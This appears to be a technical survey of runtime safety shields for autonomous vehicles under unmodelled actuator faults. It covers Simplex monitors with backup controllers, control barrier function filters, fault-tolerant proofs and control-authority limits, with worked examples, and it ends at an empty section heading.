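# Runtime safety shields for autonomous systems with unseen actuator faults

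## How shields work and why actuator faults threaten them

A runtime safety shield checks the commands of an autonomous system's controller while the system runs, and replaces or alters any that could lead to harm. The controller may be a neural network, a complicated flight program or a human pilot. The shield is usually much simpler, so engineers can analyse it without analysing the controller. Several research communities developed the idea independently, under names such as runtime assurance, safety filtering, sandboxing and active collision avoidance.

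The F-16 fighter carries one such system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out of its dive (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

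The rescue used the same control surfaces as the pilot. An actuator is a part that turns a command into force or motion, such as a motor, a rotor or a control surface. An actuator fault is any lasting difference between the command an actuator receives and what it does. A badly trained controller doesn't weaken the shield's corrections, but a weak elevator weakens them as much as every other command sent through it. Designers can't list in advance every way an actuator may fail, so testers use held-out faults, which the designers kept out of the training and tuning of the controller, monitor and shield.

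### A model of actuator faults

One line of algebra covers many faults:

applied command = effectiveness × commanded value + offset

or v = e·u + b, where u is the commanded value, v the value the actuator applies, e a number between 0 and 1, and b the offset. Stolte (2021), in *Actuator Fault-Tolerant Vehicle Motion Control*, surveyed 172 publications on road vehicles and found this description alongside another, which states only the range of outputs that the damaged actuator can still reach. The two largely coincide. A stuck actuator, for instance, is one whose range has shrunk to a point.

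*Robust Auto-landing Control of an agile Regional Jet Using Fuzzy Q-learning* (2023) applies the equation to a simulated elevator that gets worse in stages. After 12 seconds of flight, the elevator delivers 0.3 times the command, minus 0.7°. A command of 5° then produces only 0.8°, and a command of 2° produces −0.1°, a small deflection in the wrong direction.

| Condition | Effectiveness e | Offset b |
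|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of effectiveness | between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Total failure | 0 | 0 |
| Stuck | 0 | constant |
| Runaway | 0 | moves towards the mechanical stop |
| Oscillation added to the command | 1 | sine wave |
| Oscillation in place of the command | 0 | sine wave |
| Delayed or slow | no fixed value | no fixed value |

The runaway and oscillating cases fit the model less well because their offset changes with time. *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016) defines a runaway as an unwanted deflection that can continue to the stops if undetected. It attributes oscillations mostly to a faulty electrical component or a broken mechanical part, and calls an oscillation "liquid" when it adds to the normal signal and "solid" when it replaces the signal. A shield's corrections therefore still get through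 during a liquid oscillation, with a disturbance added, but not during a solid one.

The model cannot describe a slow actuator. Varga and Ossmann, in *LPV model-based robust diagnosis of flight actuator faults*, represent a healthy hydraulic actuator as a lag, dv/dt = k(u − v), where the gain k sets the speed of response and varies with the air loads on the surface. If a fault lowers k, the surface still reaches the right position, but late. Its position at any moment depends on past commands as well as the present one, so no fixed e and b can reproduce it. The same is true of a pure delay.

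A fault in one actuator can also affect its neighbors. In *Seamless Active Morphing Wing Simultaneous Gust and Maneuver Load Alleviation* (2020), a failed adhesive bond disabled the ninth actuator of a flexible wing. Because forces travel through the wing's skin, the effectiveness of the eighth and tenth actuators changed too. A model that assigns the fault to one actuator would have missed that change.

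Most research focuses on the easier faults in the table. Among the publications Stolte covers, 66 consider a drive or brake that gives no torque and 54 consider one with a reduced torque range, but few consider time-varying faults. Some models also exclude certain faults by assumption. *Appointed-Time Fault-Tolerant Control for Flexible Hypersonic Vehicles with Unmeasurable States* (2025) uses the equation above with an unknown constant offset but requires e to be greater than zero, so its results do not apply to a stuck surface.

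The important quantity for a shield is the remaining control authority, which is the range of forces and moments that the working actuators can still produce. *Design, Modeling and Control for a Tilt-rotor VTOL UAV* (2022) calculates this range for a drone that can both hover and fly on wings. One failed motor reduces the range sharply in either mode of flight, a failed elevator reduces the available pitching moment, and a failed aileron reduces the available rolling moment. *Evaluating the Effects of Control Surfaces Failure on the GTM* (2019) maps which steady manoeuvres NASA's Generic Transport Model, an airliner model, can still perform after failures of varying severity in its lateral control surfaces.

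### Monitors that switch to a backup controller

Every shield must distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that will stay acceptable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car moving at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall; the car has not hit the wall yet, but it will. The shield must therefore keep the system inside a "safe set" of states that excludes this one. The size of the safe set depends on how hard the car can brake.

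The Simplex arrangement, the older of the two main designs, pairs the unverified controller with a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The monitor is software that watches the system and reports when a stated condition is broken or about to be. The backup controller is simpler and trusted. In a common version the cycle runs as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor uses a model of the vehicle to predict the state that would follow.
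3. It checks whether that state lies in the safe set. If engineers could not compute the set in advance, the monitor simulates the backup controller from the predicted state and checks that the vehicle stays within limits and ends somewhere known to be safe, such as at rest or in a holding circle.
4. If the check succeeds, the decision logic passes the command on. Otherwise it switches to the backup controller.
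5. A release rule determines when the main controller gets command back, either as soon as the danger has passed or after some further condition, such as a reset by a human operator.

The safety argument is inductive. The vehicle starts in a state from which the backup controller can save it, and every command that passes the check leads to another such state. The backup controller can therefore always save the vehicle, provided the controller's commands have the effect the model predicts.

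Suppose a car approaching a wall can brake at 1 unit at most. Its stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking, so the monitor allows a speed of up to 2 at a distance of 2 from the wall. If the brakes work at only 40%, the stopping distance from that speed becomes 5, and the car hits the wall at a speed of about 1.5 even with the backup controller braking as hard as it can. The monitor raises no alarm earlier because its model assumes full braking, which would have stopped the car in time.

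Good shields are especially vulnerable to this because their designers want them to act late. For Auto GCAS, test pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they became uncomfortable. From their responses, the designers concluded that pilots would not find an automatic recovery a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. A shield tuned this way wins its users' trust but has little margin for a weak actuator. Hobbs and colleagues also list a requirement that Auto GCAS not begin a recovery if a subsystem supporting it has failed, which is prudent but means that some faults remove the protection entirely.

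### Filters that find the nearest safe command

The other main design has no abrupt switch. A safety filter alters the command continuously and by as little as possible. It applies to systems of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where x is the state, f describes how the state moves when the command is zero, and g describes what the command adds. The designer chooses a control barrier function h, a function of the state that is non-negative inside the safe set and negative outside it. The filter then allows only commands that satisfy

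L_f h + L_g h u ≥ −α(h)

The term L_f h is the rate at which h would change with no command, and L_g h u is the command's contribution, so the left side is the rate of change of h. The function α is zero at zero and increases with h. The condition therefore limits how fast h may fall. The limit tightens as the system nears the edge of the safe set, and at the edge h may not fall at all. The filter picks the command that meets this condition and is closest to the controller's original command. Because the condition is linear in u, this is a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

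Choosing h is the hard part. In the car example, twice the distance to the wall minus the speed squared works. Distance alone does not, because braking changes the speed at once and the distance only afterwards, so the braking command does not appear in the rate of change of h. The working formula assumes a maximum braking of 1, so the definition of safety depends on an assumption about the actuator.

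The condition must also be achievable. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the quadratic program may have no solution when the safety constraint and the actuator limits conflict. The software then returns an error, but it can also return an error when the numerical solver fails on a solvable problem. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2026) gives a direct way to distinguish the two cases when there is a single safety constraint and each actuator has its own limits. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller for when the filter finds no answer, so in practice the two designs are often combined.

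### Shields built from logical specifications

Computer scientists build shields from rules about sequences of events instead of equations of motion. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2016) places a shield between a drone's mission planner and its autopilot, where it corrects waypoints. Typical rules are that the drone must leave a restricted zone within two time steps, and that once its battery is low it must reach a landing site within ten. An algorithm turns each rule into an automaton (a diagram of states and permitted moves), combines the automata, and solves the result as a game against the environment. The solution identifies which outputs keep every rule satisfiable whatever happens next, and the shield overwrites the others. An early type, the k-stabilizing shield, is guaranteed to return control to the planner within k steps of an error. No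 such shield exists in the drone example, because after one correction the planner may keep issuing waypoints based on a position the drone has left. An admissible shield returns control within a guaranteed number of steps where that is possible, and otherwise as soon as the planner's later commands allow. These guarantees apply to the map of waypoints. They assume that the lower-level flight controls can still get the drone from one waypoint to the next, which may not be true after a motor fails.

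### What a fault does to an uninformed filter

A system with one state and one actuator is enough to show the damage an actuator fault can do. Let dx/dt = u − 1, so that x falls at a rate of 1 when u = 0, and suppose safety requires x ≥ 0. With h = x and α(h) = h, the barrier condition is u − 1 ≥ −x. At x = 0.5 the filter needs u ≥ 0.5, and if the controller requests less, the filter commands exactly 0.5.

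With a healthy actuator, x falls at 0.5, the fastest rate the condition allows, and its fall keeps slowing so that it never crosses zero. An actuator at 40% effectiveness delivers 0.2 instead of 0.5, so x falls at 0.8.

The filter measures x at every instant and raises its command as x drops, but this feedback is too weak to keep x from crossing the boundary. At the boundary, the filter commands 1, the actuator delivers 0.4, and x is still falling at a rate of 0.6. Solving the equation puts the crossing at about 0.72 time units after the start. If the filter keeps applying the same formula beyond the boundary, and the actuator has no upper limit, x eventually settles at −1.5.

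This outcome agrees with a more general result in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025), which treats the applied input as the intended input plus an error. The paper shows that a suitably strengthened barrier condition preserves the original safe set when the error is small, but only an inflated set when the error is larger. Here the inflated set is everything above −1.5. That is tolerable only if the system can safely enter the region between 0 and −1.5, where an aircraft might hit the ground. Loss of effectiveness is also difficult to handle with such theorems because the error grows with the size of the shield's command.

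Telling the filter about the fault prevents a violation only if the actuator can still deliver enough control. An informed filter would command 1.25 at x = 0.5, so that the actuator delivers 0.5, and 2.5 at the boundary. But if the largest possible command is 2, the actuator delivers at most 0.8, which is less than the 1 needed to hold x still, and every starting state ends in a violation. With this command limit, the same happens whenever effectiveness drops below 50%. The informed filter finds permissible commands until x reaches 0.2 and then has no solution. An actuator stuck at 0.2 is worse, because commands no longer have any effect. A fault can therefore defeat a shield by making its model wrong or by removing the control authority it needs, and better information fixes only the first problem.

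Faults can also destabilise a filter while it is correcting. Engineers measure a control loop's reserve by its gain margin, the factor by which its amplification can change before it becomes unstable, and its phase margin, the extra lag it can tolerate. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) examines a filter that limits an aircraft's pitch rate. The loop kept the margins of the original design while the filter was inactive, but lost both when the filter acted to keep the pitch rate within bounds. A loss of effectiveness changes the gain and a slow actuator adds lag, so in this one example, with one filter design, the loop would have no reserve against either fault during a correction. *Stability Margins of CBF-QP Safety Filters* (2026) observes more broadly that most work on the robustness of barrier functions certifies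 that the system stays in the safe set, but does not measure how much stability remains once the filter acts.

### Passive and active fault tolerance

One of the two broad ways to prepare for actuator faults is passive fault tolerance, which uses one fixed design for all the faults considered. An example is the controller in *Soft Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning for Fault Tolerant Flight Control* (2022), which learned by trial and error in simulation. When the simulated ailerons lost 70% of their effectiveness, the aircraft lagged behind its commands, and the controller responded by more than doubling the aileron deflection, without any diagnosis of the fault. The ailerons had enough travel left for this, so the aircraft tracked the commanded roll almost as before, with the roll rate down by at most 6%. The morphing wing with the broken bond was another, unplanned test of passive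 fault tolerance. The experimenters were short of time, so they switched off the dead servo and ran the controller with the effectiveness values they had measured on the healthy wing.

A passive shield can enforce a barrier condition that holds for every fault in a stated set, but this makes it conservative. If the filter in the example above must allow for any effectiveness down to 60%, it has to command about 0.83 at x = 0.5. With a healthy actuator, the filter then overrides the controller by more than safety requires, and it does so on every flight, even if the fault never occurs.

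Active fault tolerance identifies a fault and then adapts to it. The first step, called fault detection and isolation, determines whether a fault has occurred and which actuator has it. *An integrated interpretable control effectiveness learning and nonlinear control allocation methodology* (2026) simulates a flight in which a rudder sticks after 1.5 seconds. The onboard model's predicted accelerations drift away from the measured ones, and once the gap passes a threshold, the software updates the model and shifts control to the healthy surfaces. Tracking recovers after a short transient.

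Other designs assume that a diagnosis of the fault is available. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes stuck ailerons and rudders with six numbers, two for each surface, and assumes these are available in flight, for example from a module that compares commanded with measured positions. *An H∞ Cooperative Fault Recovery Control of Multi-Agent Systems* (2015) states a guarantee that allows the diagnosis to come late and misjudge the severity, but requires it to identify the right actuator and the right type of fault. An active design can be less cautious than a passive one, but it depends on a diagnosis that takes time. In the example above, the uninformed filter leaves 0.72 time units for the diagnosis.

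### Soundness, and the difference between safety and the mission

A shield is sound if, whenever its stated assumptions hold, a command it allows cannot lead out of the safe set. An actuator fault can break those assumptions. The filter that let x fall below zero was sound, but its proof assumed an actuator effectiveness of 1 and no longer applied once the fault changed that value. Hobbs and colleagues similarly warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system departs from it significantly. A claim of soundness therefore means little until one has checked what the proof assumes about the actuators.

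A sound shield also guarantees only the conditions in its specification. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives a linear system in which a filter can keep the barrier function non-negative while other parts of the state grow without bound. On an aircraft, a filter that protects only altitude could in principle do so by sacrificing airspeed.

A sound shield may still keep the vehicle from finishing its task. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) points out that a controller that reliably reaches its goal may no longer do so once a filter is added. The filter may also create new resting points, some of them stable, where the vehicle settles short of the goal and stays. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle the emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which take over for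 the rest of the task and may perform it less well. The choice between them becomes urgent after a lasting actuator fault, because the main controller may be unable to fly the damaged vehicle when control is returned to it. If a drone loses a motor and lands safely in the nearest empty field, an experiment that counts only completed missions would record the flight as a failure.

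## Proofs that cover a fixed set of faults

A shield can be sound for an untested fault, provided its proof covers a set of faults that includes that one. Take the falling system from the previous section, dx/dt = u − 1, and suppose its designers prove that x stays non-negative for every actuator effectiveness between 60% and 100%. If effectiveness drops to 73% in service, the proof still applies, even if no one tested that value. The designers only need to check each command at 60% and 100%, because the barrier condition is linear in the effectiveness for a given command, so a command that satisfies it at both ends also satisfies it everywhere in between.

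A proof can show that the shield works for every fault in the set, but engineers must use their knowledge of motors, gears and wiring to judge whether real faults will fall inside it.

### One command for every fault

Garg, Dawson and colleagues (2023), in *Model-free Neural Fault Detection and Isolation for Safe Control*, extend the control barrier function to faults. They consider a vehicle with m actuators, one of which may fail completely at an unknown time. They write the fault as an addition Δu to the command u, so the vehicle receives u + Δu. If actuator 2 fails, Δu cancels the second entry of u and leaves the others unchanged. The fault set contains m such additions, one for each actuator.

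They call the barrier function h fault-tolerant if, at every state, the actuator limits allow some command u for which

L_f h + L_g h (u + Δu) ≥ −α(h) for every Δu in the set.

This differs from the ordinary barrier condition because the shield chooses the command before the worst fault is selected, so one command has to work for all m faults. A shield that finds such a command doesn't have to identify which motor has failed.

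The theorem of Garg and colleagues concerns any controller that always picks its command from those that pass this test, and whose command changes smoothly enough with the state for the motion to be well defined. Such a controller keeps the system safe under any fault in the set. They leave out the proof because it follows the one for ordinary barrier functions:

1. The system starts in the safe set, so h is zero or more.
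2. One of the listed faults occurs. The command satisfies the inequality for all of them, so it satisfies it for this one, and h falls no faster than α(h).
3. Compare h with a quantity y that starts at the same value and falls as fast as the inequality permits, dy/dt = −α(y). Since α is zero at zero, y cannot cross zero.
4. h never drops below y, so h never becomes negative.

Because step 2 holds at every instant, the fault may begin at any time, and may even move from one motor to another.

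The theorem's coverage depends on its fault set, which here contains the total loss of one motor. If the designer adds the healthy vehicle to the set, the proof also covers every partial loss in a single motor, since a weakened motor lies between a healthy one and a dead one. The proof does not cover a stuck motor or the loss of two motors.

Requiring a single command to work for all faults can also be too strict. If one rotor of a quadrotor fails, the opposite rotor tips the craft over unless its thrust also drops to zero. A command that kept the craft balanced under each of the four possible failures would therefore have to switch off every rotor. Garg and colleagues later weaken their condition so that each fault may have its own command. Their system trains one barrier function per motor and uses a learned fault detector to choose among them. The theorem about a single command therefore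 does not establish the safety of that system, which also depends on the detector identifying the right motor.

Their filter also has a smaller gap. It computes the missing thrust before it solves for the command, but the missing thrust is the negative of that command. Writing the inequality once for each motor, with that motor's term left out, would avoid the problem and still give a quadratic program.

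The vehicle's state at the moment of failure also matters. At a distance of 2 from the wall, the car from the previous section can safely travel at a speed of 2 with full brakes, but only at about 1.26 with brakes at 40%. A car travelling at 1.8 when the brakes weaken is inside the safe set for full brakes but outside the smaller set for weakened brakes. A shield that uses the larger set until a fault occurs and the smaller one afterwards cannot guarantee that car's safety. For the proof to hold through the failure, the shield must keep the vehicle inside the smaller set from the start.

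### Two actuators and a disturbance

A system with one state and two actuators shows which faults a set can include. Let

dx/dt = u1 + u2 + d

where each actuator can deliver anything between −1 and 1, and d is a disturbance such as a gust, never larger than 0.4 in either direction. Safety requires x ≥ 0. At the boundary, the shield needs to stop x from falling even when d = −0.4. The table gives the best it can do when every working actuator pushes upwards at full strength.

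| Condition of one actuator | Worst-case net push at x = 0 |
|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 + 1 − 0.4 = 1.6 |
| Dead | 1 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Stuck at −0.5 | 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 |
| Stuck at −1 | 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4 |

An actuator stuck at s leaves a net push of 0.6 + s, so a guarantee is possible for any stuck position down to −0.6. If designers prove their shield for every stuck position from −0.5 upwards, the proof also covers an actuator that sticks at −0.37, even though nobody chose that value in advance. The shield also does not need to identify which actuator is stuck, because commanding both to 1 at the boundary works in either case.

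With the actuator stuck at −1, the healthy one can at most cancel it. With no disturbance, x can stay constant, and the vehicle may well survive. If the disturbance stays at −0.4, x falls at a rate of at least 0.4 whatever the shield commands, so no shield can guarantee safety.

Covering the faults restricts the vehicle even while it is healthy. With α(h) = h, a shield that allows for either actuator sticking at any value of −0.5 or above must keep both commands at or above 0.9 − x. In calm conditions, a healthy vehicle under this shield cannot descend below x = 0.9, whereas a filter that assumes healthy actuators would let it descend to 0.4.

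The set of faults should also include the case with no faults. If it contains only a dead first actuator and a dead second actuator, then at x = 1 the shield accepts −0.6 for both commands, because each command satisfies the barrier condition when the other actuator is dead. When both actuators work, x can fall at a rate of 1.6, but the barrier condition allows a rate of only 1.

The shield in this example allows only small violations when a fault is just outside the proven set. Suppose the designers covered stuck positions down to −0.5 and the actuator sticks at −0.55. Under the worst disturbance, x then settles at −0.05, a small violation of the kind that *Safety Under State Uncertainty* describes with its inflated safe set. If the actuator sticks at −0.6, x settles at −0.1 with the healthy actuator at its limit. Below −0.6, the healthy actuator can't compensate any further, and x falls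 without bound.

### Why a solvable filter may still be unsafe

The filter of Garg and colleagues replaces α(h) with α·h and chooses the decay rate α together with the command, with a penalty that grows with α². This makes the quadratic program easier to solve, and they state that a solution exists at every state in the interior of the safe set. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (2021) had already introduced a free decay rate to guarantee a solution wherever h is positive.

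Such a solution does not by itself make the system safe. Inside the safe set h is positive, so a large enough α permits any rate of fall. With the actuator stuck at −1, the disturbance at its worst and the healthy actuator pushing up at full strength, x falls at 0.4. The condition −0.4 ≥ −αx then holds as long as α is at least 0.4/x, which is 0.4 at x = 1, 4 at x = 0.1 and 40 at x = 0.01. The filter finds a solution at every moment of the descent, yet the system crosses the boundary 2.5 time units after leaving x = 1.

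At the boundary, h is zero, so α·h vanishes and no choice of α helps. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) concludes that, when the decay rate is free, certifying h reduces to finding, at each boundary point, a command that pushes the state strictly inwards. The table above shows this check for the two-actuator system.

Fixing α at 1 would not have prevented the crossing, but it would have given a warning. A filter whose model included the fault would have run out of solutions at x = 0.4, one time unit before the crossing, and could have triggered a parachute or a backup controller. Garg and colleagues cap α when they train their barrier functions, which preserves some of this warning time. With a cap of 10, the solutions would run out at x = 0.04, a tenth of a time unit before the crossing.

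Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, describes a wider habit behind this problem, in which researchers pick h from the geometry, such as the distance to an obstacle, and then apply the barrier theorem without showing that a suitable command always exists. The theorem then amounts to the claim that the system is safe if some controller keeps it safe. Kim calls such an h a candidate and reserves the term "control barrier function" for one that passes this check under the true actuator limits. A fault narrows those limits, so a function that passed for the healthy vehicle becomes a candidate again.

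For linear systems with linear safety limits, engineers can do this check without a grid of test points. Mousavi and colleagues use a linear program to check whether a filter has a solution throughout a region, and they identify conflicts that no choice of decay rate can remove. Repeating the calculation with the limits that remain after each fault would show for which faults the filter still has a solution, provided it has information about the fault.

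Kim also warns about demonstrations on robots that stay still when their motors stop. Such a robot, modelled as dx/dt = u, is safe among fixed obstacles as soon as the command is zero. A dead motor is therefore harmless, so a test with dead motors would show little about a shield. A stuck motor is a harder test because it keeps the robot moving towards the obstacle.

### Limits set by control authority

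The actuator stuck at −1 defeats every shield because the rest of the vehicle cannot counteract it. *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) develops a general theory of this limit. In its model, a lost actuator may produce any output within its range and change it at any time, including outputs that an attacker chooses to do the most damage. The motivating case is the International Space Station, which lost control of its attitude for 45 minutes when a software failure fired the thrusters of the newly docked Nauka module. Other thrusters pushed back until Nauka ran out of fuel.

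Their model separates the two kinds of actuator:

dx/dt = Ax + Bu + Cw

Here A describes how the system moves on its own, u holds the commands of the working actuators, and w holds the outputs of the lost ones. These commands and outputs all lie between −1 and 1. Bouvier and Ornik compute the set Z of all net pushes that the working actuators can still guarantee after cancelling any possible w. By an older theorem of Hájek, the damaged system can reach the origin for every possible w exactly when a simpler system, driven only by pushes from Z, can reach it.

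In the two-actuator example, losing one actuator leaves only zero in Z, so nothing is left to counter the disturbance. With a third actuator of the same size, the two working ones deliver up to 2, the lost one takes away at most 1, and the disturbance takes 0.4, which leaves a push of 0.6 at the boundary. The extra actuator therefore provides a guarantee against a hostile actuator. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (2020) studies the least redundancy needed for this kind of resilience.

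If Z contains some push in every direction, Bouvier and Ornik's condition for returning to the origin from any starting state is that no part of the system's own motion grows exponentially (no eigenvalue of A has a positive real part). Bounded actuators cannot overcome such growth from arbitrarily far away. If Z lacks pushes in some directions, their full condition also requires that the system's own motion carry the available pushes into those directions, and that there be no direction in which the system can only push one way.

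They also measure how much the loss slows the system. They divide the healthy system's time to reach a target by the damaged system's worst-case time, then take the lowest ratio over all starting states. With three equal actuators, no disturbance and no natural motion, the healthy system can move at a speed of up to 3 and the damaged one at a guaranteed speed of 1, so the ratio is one third. Slower corrections leave a shield with a smaller safe set.

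Resilience in this sense overlaps only partly with the safety a shield enforces. Bouvier and Ornik ask whether the system can reach a target, and it might pass through an unsafe region on the way. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (2022) lists keeping a damaged system out of dangerous locations as future work. Their condition is also stricter than a shield needs, because it requires recovery from any state. The unstable system dx/dt = x + z, with z between −0.6 and 0.6, fails their condition, yet a shield can keep x between −0.6 and 0.6 forever. Their theory also assumes a sensor on every actuator, so that the command can respond to what the lost actuator is doing at that moment. The fault-tolerant barrier condition of Garg and colleagues does not need these sensor readings, but it requires a single command that works in every case.

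A multirotor's shape largely determines how much control authority remains after rotors fail. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Full 6-DOF Actuation Under Abrupt Total Rotor Failures*, compare three hexacopters: one with fixed rotors, one whose rotors tilt about a single axis, and one whose rotors tilt about two. A fixed rotor can only push in one direction relative to the body, so losing several quickly shrinks the range of forces and torques the vehicle can produce. Adding more fixed rotors gives limited help because they all push the same way. A rotor that tilts about two axes can provide force in directions that a failed neighbor used to cover.

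To compare the designs, Yang and colleagues calculate all the forces each craft can produce while hovering and find the largest sphere that fits inside that range, centred on the force needed to hover. The sphere's radius is the extra force available in the least favourable direction. They do the same for torques. This measure is the three-dimensional counterpart of the net push in the table above. They also account for the sudden change in force and torque when a rotor stops, because a craft may be able to hover on its remaining rotors but not recover from that change. With up to three rotors stopped, the two-axis design had larger recovery margins than the other two.

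Yang and colleagues' two controllers use no fault detection. One estimates all effects outside its model, including the loss of a rotor, as a single disturbance and cancels it. The other gradually corrects how it distributes forces among the rotors. In flight experiments, the craft hovered and followed trajectories after single and multiple failures, including hovering at a roll angle of 45° with three rotors out. The control design and analysis are restricted to failures after which the craft can still produce force and torque in every direction, so the results do not cover combinations of failures that remove this ability. A craft that loses it does not necessarily crash. For example, a quadrotor with a dead rotor gives up control of its heading but can still hold its position and altitude.

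### Proofs for one known fault and checks of a list

A proof for a single known fault can guarantee much more about the motion. Al Lawati and Akhtar (2026), in *Quasi-Static Fault-Tolerant Feedback Control of a Quadrotor under Rotor Failure*, prove that a quadrotor with one failed rotor can stay exactly on a prescribed path, whereas most shields only guarantee that a vehicle stays within some distance of its path. Under their assumptions, a quadrotor that is on the path and moving along it when the rotor fails never leaves it, and one that starts near the path converges to it exponentially.

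The controller does not control heading, so the craft may turn about its vertical axis, but it still controls position. The total thrust and two torques remain as independent inputs. Al Lawati and Akhtar describe the path as the intersection of two surfaces. The controller first calculates the thrust that brings the craft onto one surface. It then uses the two torques to bring the craft onto the other surface and to control its progress along the path. Earlier methods for the same problem required measurements of the thrust and its rate of change, but this one does not.

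Al Lawati and Akhtar's proof assumes a reliable fault detector and an instant switch to the three-rotor controller, so it leaves out the interval in which the wrong controller is flying a damaged craft. It also places no upper limit on thrust, even though the rotor opposite the failed one has to slow down to keep the craft balanced, leaving the other two to carry most of the weight. The tests, run in the physics simulator Drake, cover the same known fault. In terms of the two-actuator example, the proof covers one row of the table and assumes that the shield has correctly identified that row.

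Software can also work through a list of faults. *Formal Analysis of a Fault-Tolerant Extension of the ROSACE Flight Controller* (Bozzano, Fall and colleagues, 2026) does this for ROSACE, an open benchmark that models the altitude and speed control of a civil aircraft. The faults are in sensors, but the method would also apply to actuators. Each measured quantity has three sensors, any combination of which may become noisy or drift towards zero. A model checker, a program that explores the possible behaviors of a formal model, generates scenarios that together meet a stated coverage target. The tools then simulate each scenario and check the recorded flight against exact requirements. For example, after a command to climb at 2.5 m/s, the vertical speed must settle to within 5% of the step within 10 seconds.

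This guarantees that the tests reached every kind of scenario in the coverage target, but it doesn't cover the values in between. If a simulation uses one rate of drift, a sensor that drifts at twice that rate is a new case. A barrier proof covers the values in between through its inequality, but only for systems simple enough to have such a proof. The ROSACE voting rule also shows how a protection can depend on its fault set. The voter averages the two sensors that agree and discards the third. If two sensors drift at the same rate, they still agree, so the voter discards the healthy one.

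### When the vehicle differs from the model

Even a fault inside the proven set can defeat a shield if the rest of the model is wrong. The model often differs from the real system in timing, because the barrier theorem assumes that the filter corrects its command continuously, while a flight computer reads its sensors at intervals and holds each command until the next reading. Kim advises authors to state whether their claim is about continuous correction or commands held between readings.

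In the two-actuator example, let α(h) = γh. A larger γ makes fault tolerance less restrictive, because the height below which a healthy vehicle cannot descend drops from 0.9 to 0.9/γ. But a filter that reads x once every T time units may allow a fall of up to γxT before the next reading. This fall must not exceed x, so γT can be at most 1. With γ = 4 and T = 0.5, a filter that reads x = 0.5 allows a fall rate of 2, and x can reach −0.5 by the next reading. ROSACE updates its elevator command 50 times a second, which would limit γ to 50 per second in a system this simple. Any further delay between the measurement and the movement of the actuator lowers the limit.

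Another difference can lie in the parts of the state that h does not constrain. The filter mentioned in the previous section kept its barrier function non-negative while other parts of the state grew without bound. *When are safety filters safe?* derives conditions that prevent this. A barrier filter enforces an inequality, so it acts on the unconstrained part of the state like an input that is never negative. The main condition is that an input of one sign is enough to bring that part to rest when h is held at zero. The paper also requires, among other things, that the permitted decay rate be fast enough. The analysis places no limits on the actuators, and a fault can change how the unconstrained part responds, so a designer who relies on these conditions would have to recheck them for every fault in the set, using the control authority that each fault leaves.

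The third difference concerns stability. As mentioned earlier, the filter in *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* removed the control loop's gain and phase margins while it was acting. The example has two states, and the filter keeps the second, a rate of rotation, between −30 and 30. Without the filter, the loop has a gain margin of 8.14 dB, a factor of about 2.6 in either direction, and a phase margin of 47.2°. Judged by the gain margin, the loop could lose around 60% of its actuator's effect and remain stable.

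The margins disappear because the filter overrides the controller without correcting the angle. While it acts, it sets the rotation according to how close the rate is to its limit. A small error in the angle then stays the same size, but it starts to grow if the actuator weakens at all and the filter doesn't account for it. A calculation with the paper's numbers shows that at 90% effectiveness the error would multiply by about 2.5 every 5 time units.

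This matters more the longer the filter acts. At a rate of 30, the system moves from zero to its target of 8 in about a quarter of a time unit, so such slow growth would hardly show. In the paper's simulations, which used a healthy actuator, the filtered system reached its target without breaking the limit. An aircraft with a weak actuator would be in more danger if a filter held it against its limit for a long time. The result comes from one simple example, but it shows that a proof that a system stays within a limit can hold even when the loop has no tolerance for a fault.

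The paper's remedy is to filter the reference, the value that the pilot or autopilot asks the controller to reach, and leave the controller's output alone. The filter uses a model of the vehicle and controller together to find the nearest reference for which the combined system satisfies the barrier condition. The controller then follows that reference as usual. The paper applies this method to a missile whose controller has margins of at least 16 dB and 70°. According to the paper, the filter should also help with certification, because engineers can add it to an existing aircraft without changing the control law.

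Moving the filter does not fully isolate it from the loop. The filtered reference still depends on the state, so it adds a feedback path of its own and can shift the speed at which errors die out. The paper gives a condition that limits the shift:

‖B_cl‖ · L_π < λ_min(Q) / (2‖P‖)

On the left, B_cl describes how strongly the reference drives the system, and L_π is the largest change in the filtered reference per unit change in the state. On the right, P and Q come from a standard stability calculation for the unfiltered loop, using a decay rate chosen by the designer, and together they measure that loop's stability margin. If the inequality holds, small errors still decay at least as fast as the chosen rate while the filter acts. A second theorem extends this to the full nonlinear motion, but only near an operating point and for a constant requested reference. A steep α makes the filter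 react more sharply, which can violate the inequality, so the designer again must trade freedom near the limit against robustness.

The remedy relies on a combined model of the vehicle and controller that assumes healthy fins. A weak or stuck fin changes both the barrier condition and the reserve. To extend the guarantee to such faults, a designer would have to prove the condition for a range of damaged fins, or have the filter estimate the damage in flight and update its model.

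## Proofs that depend on identifying the fault in flight

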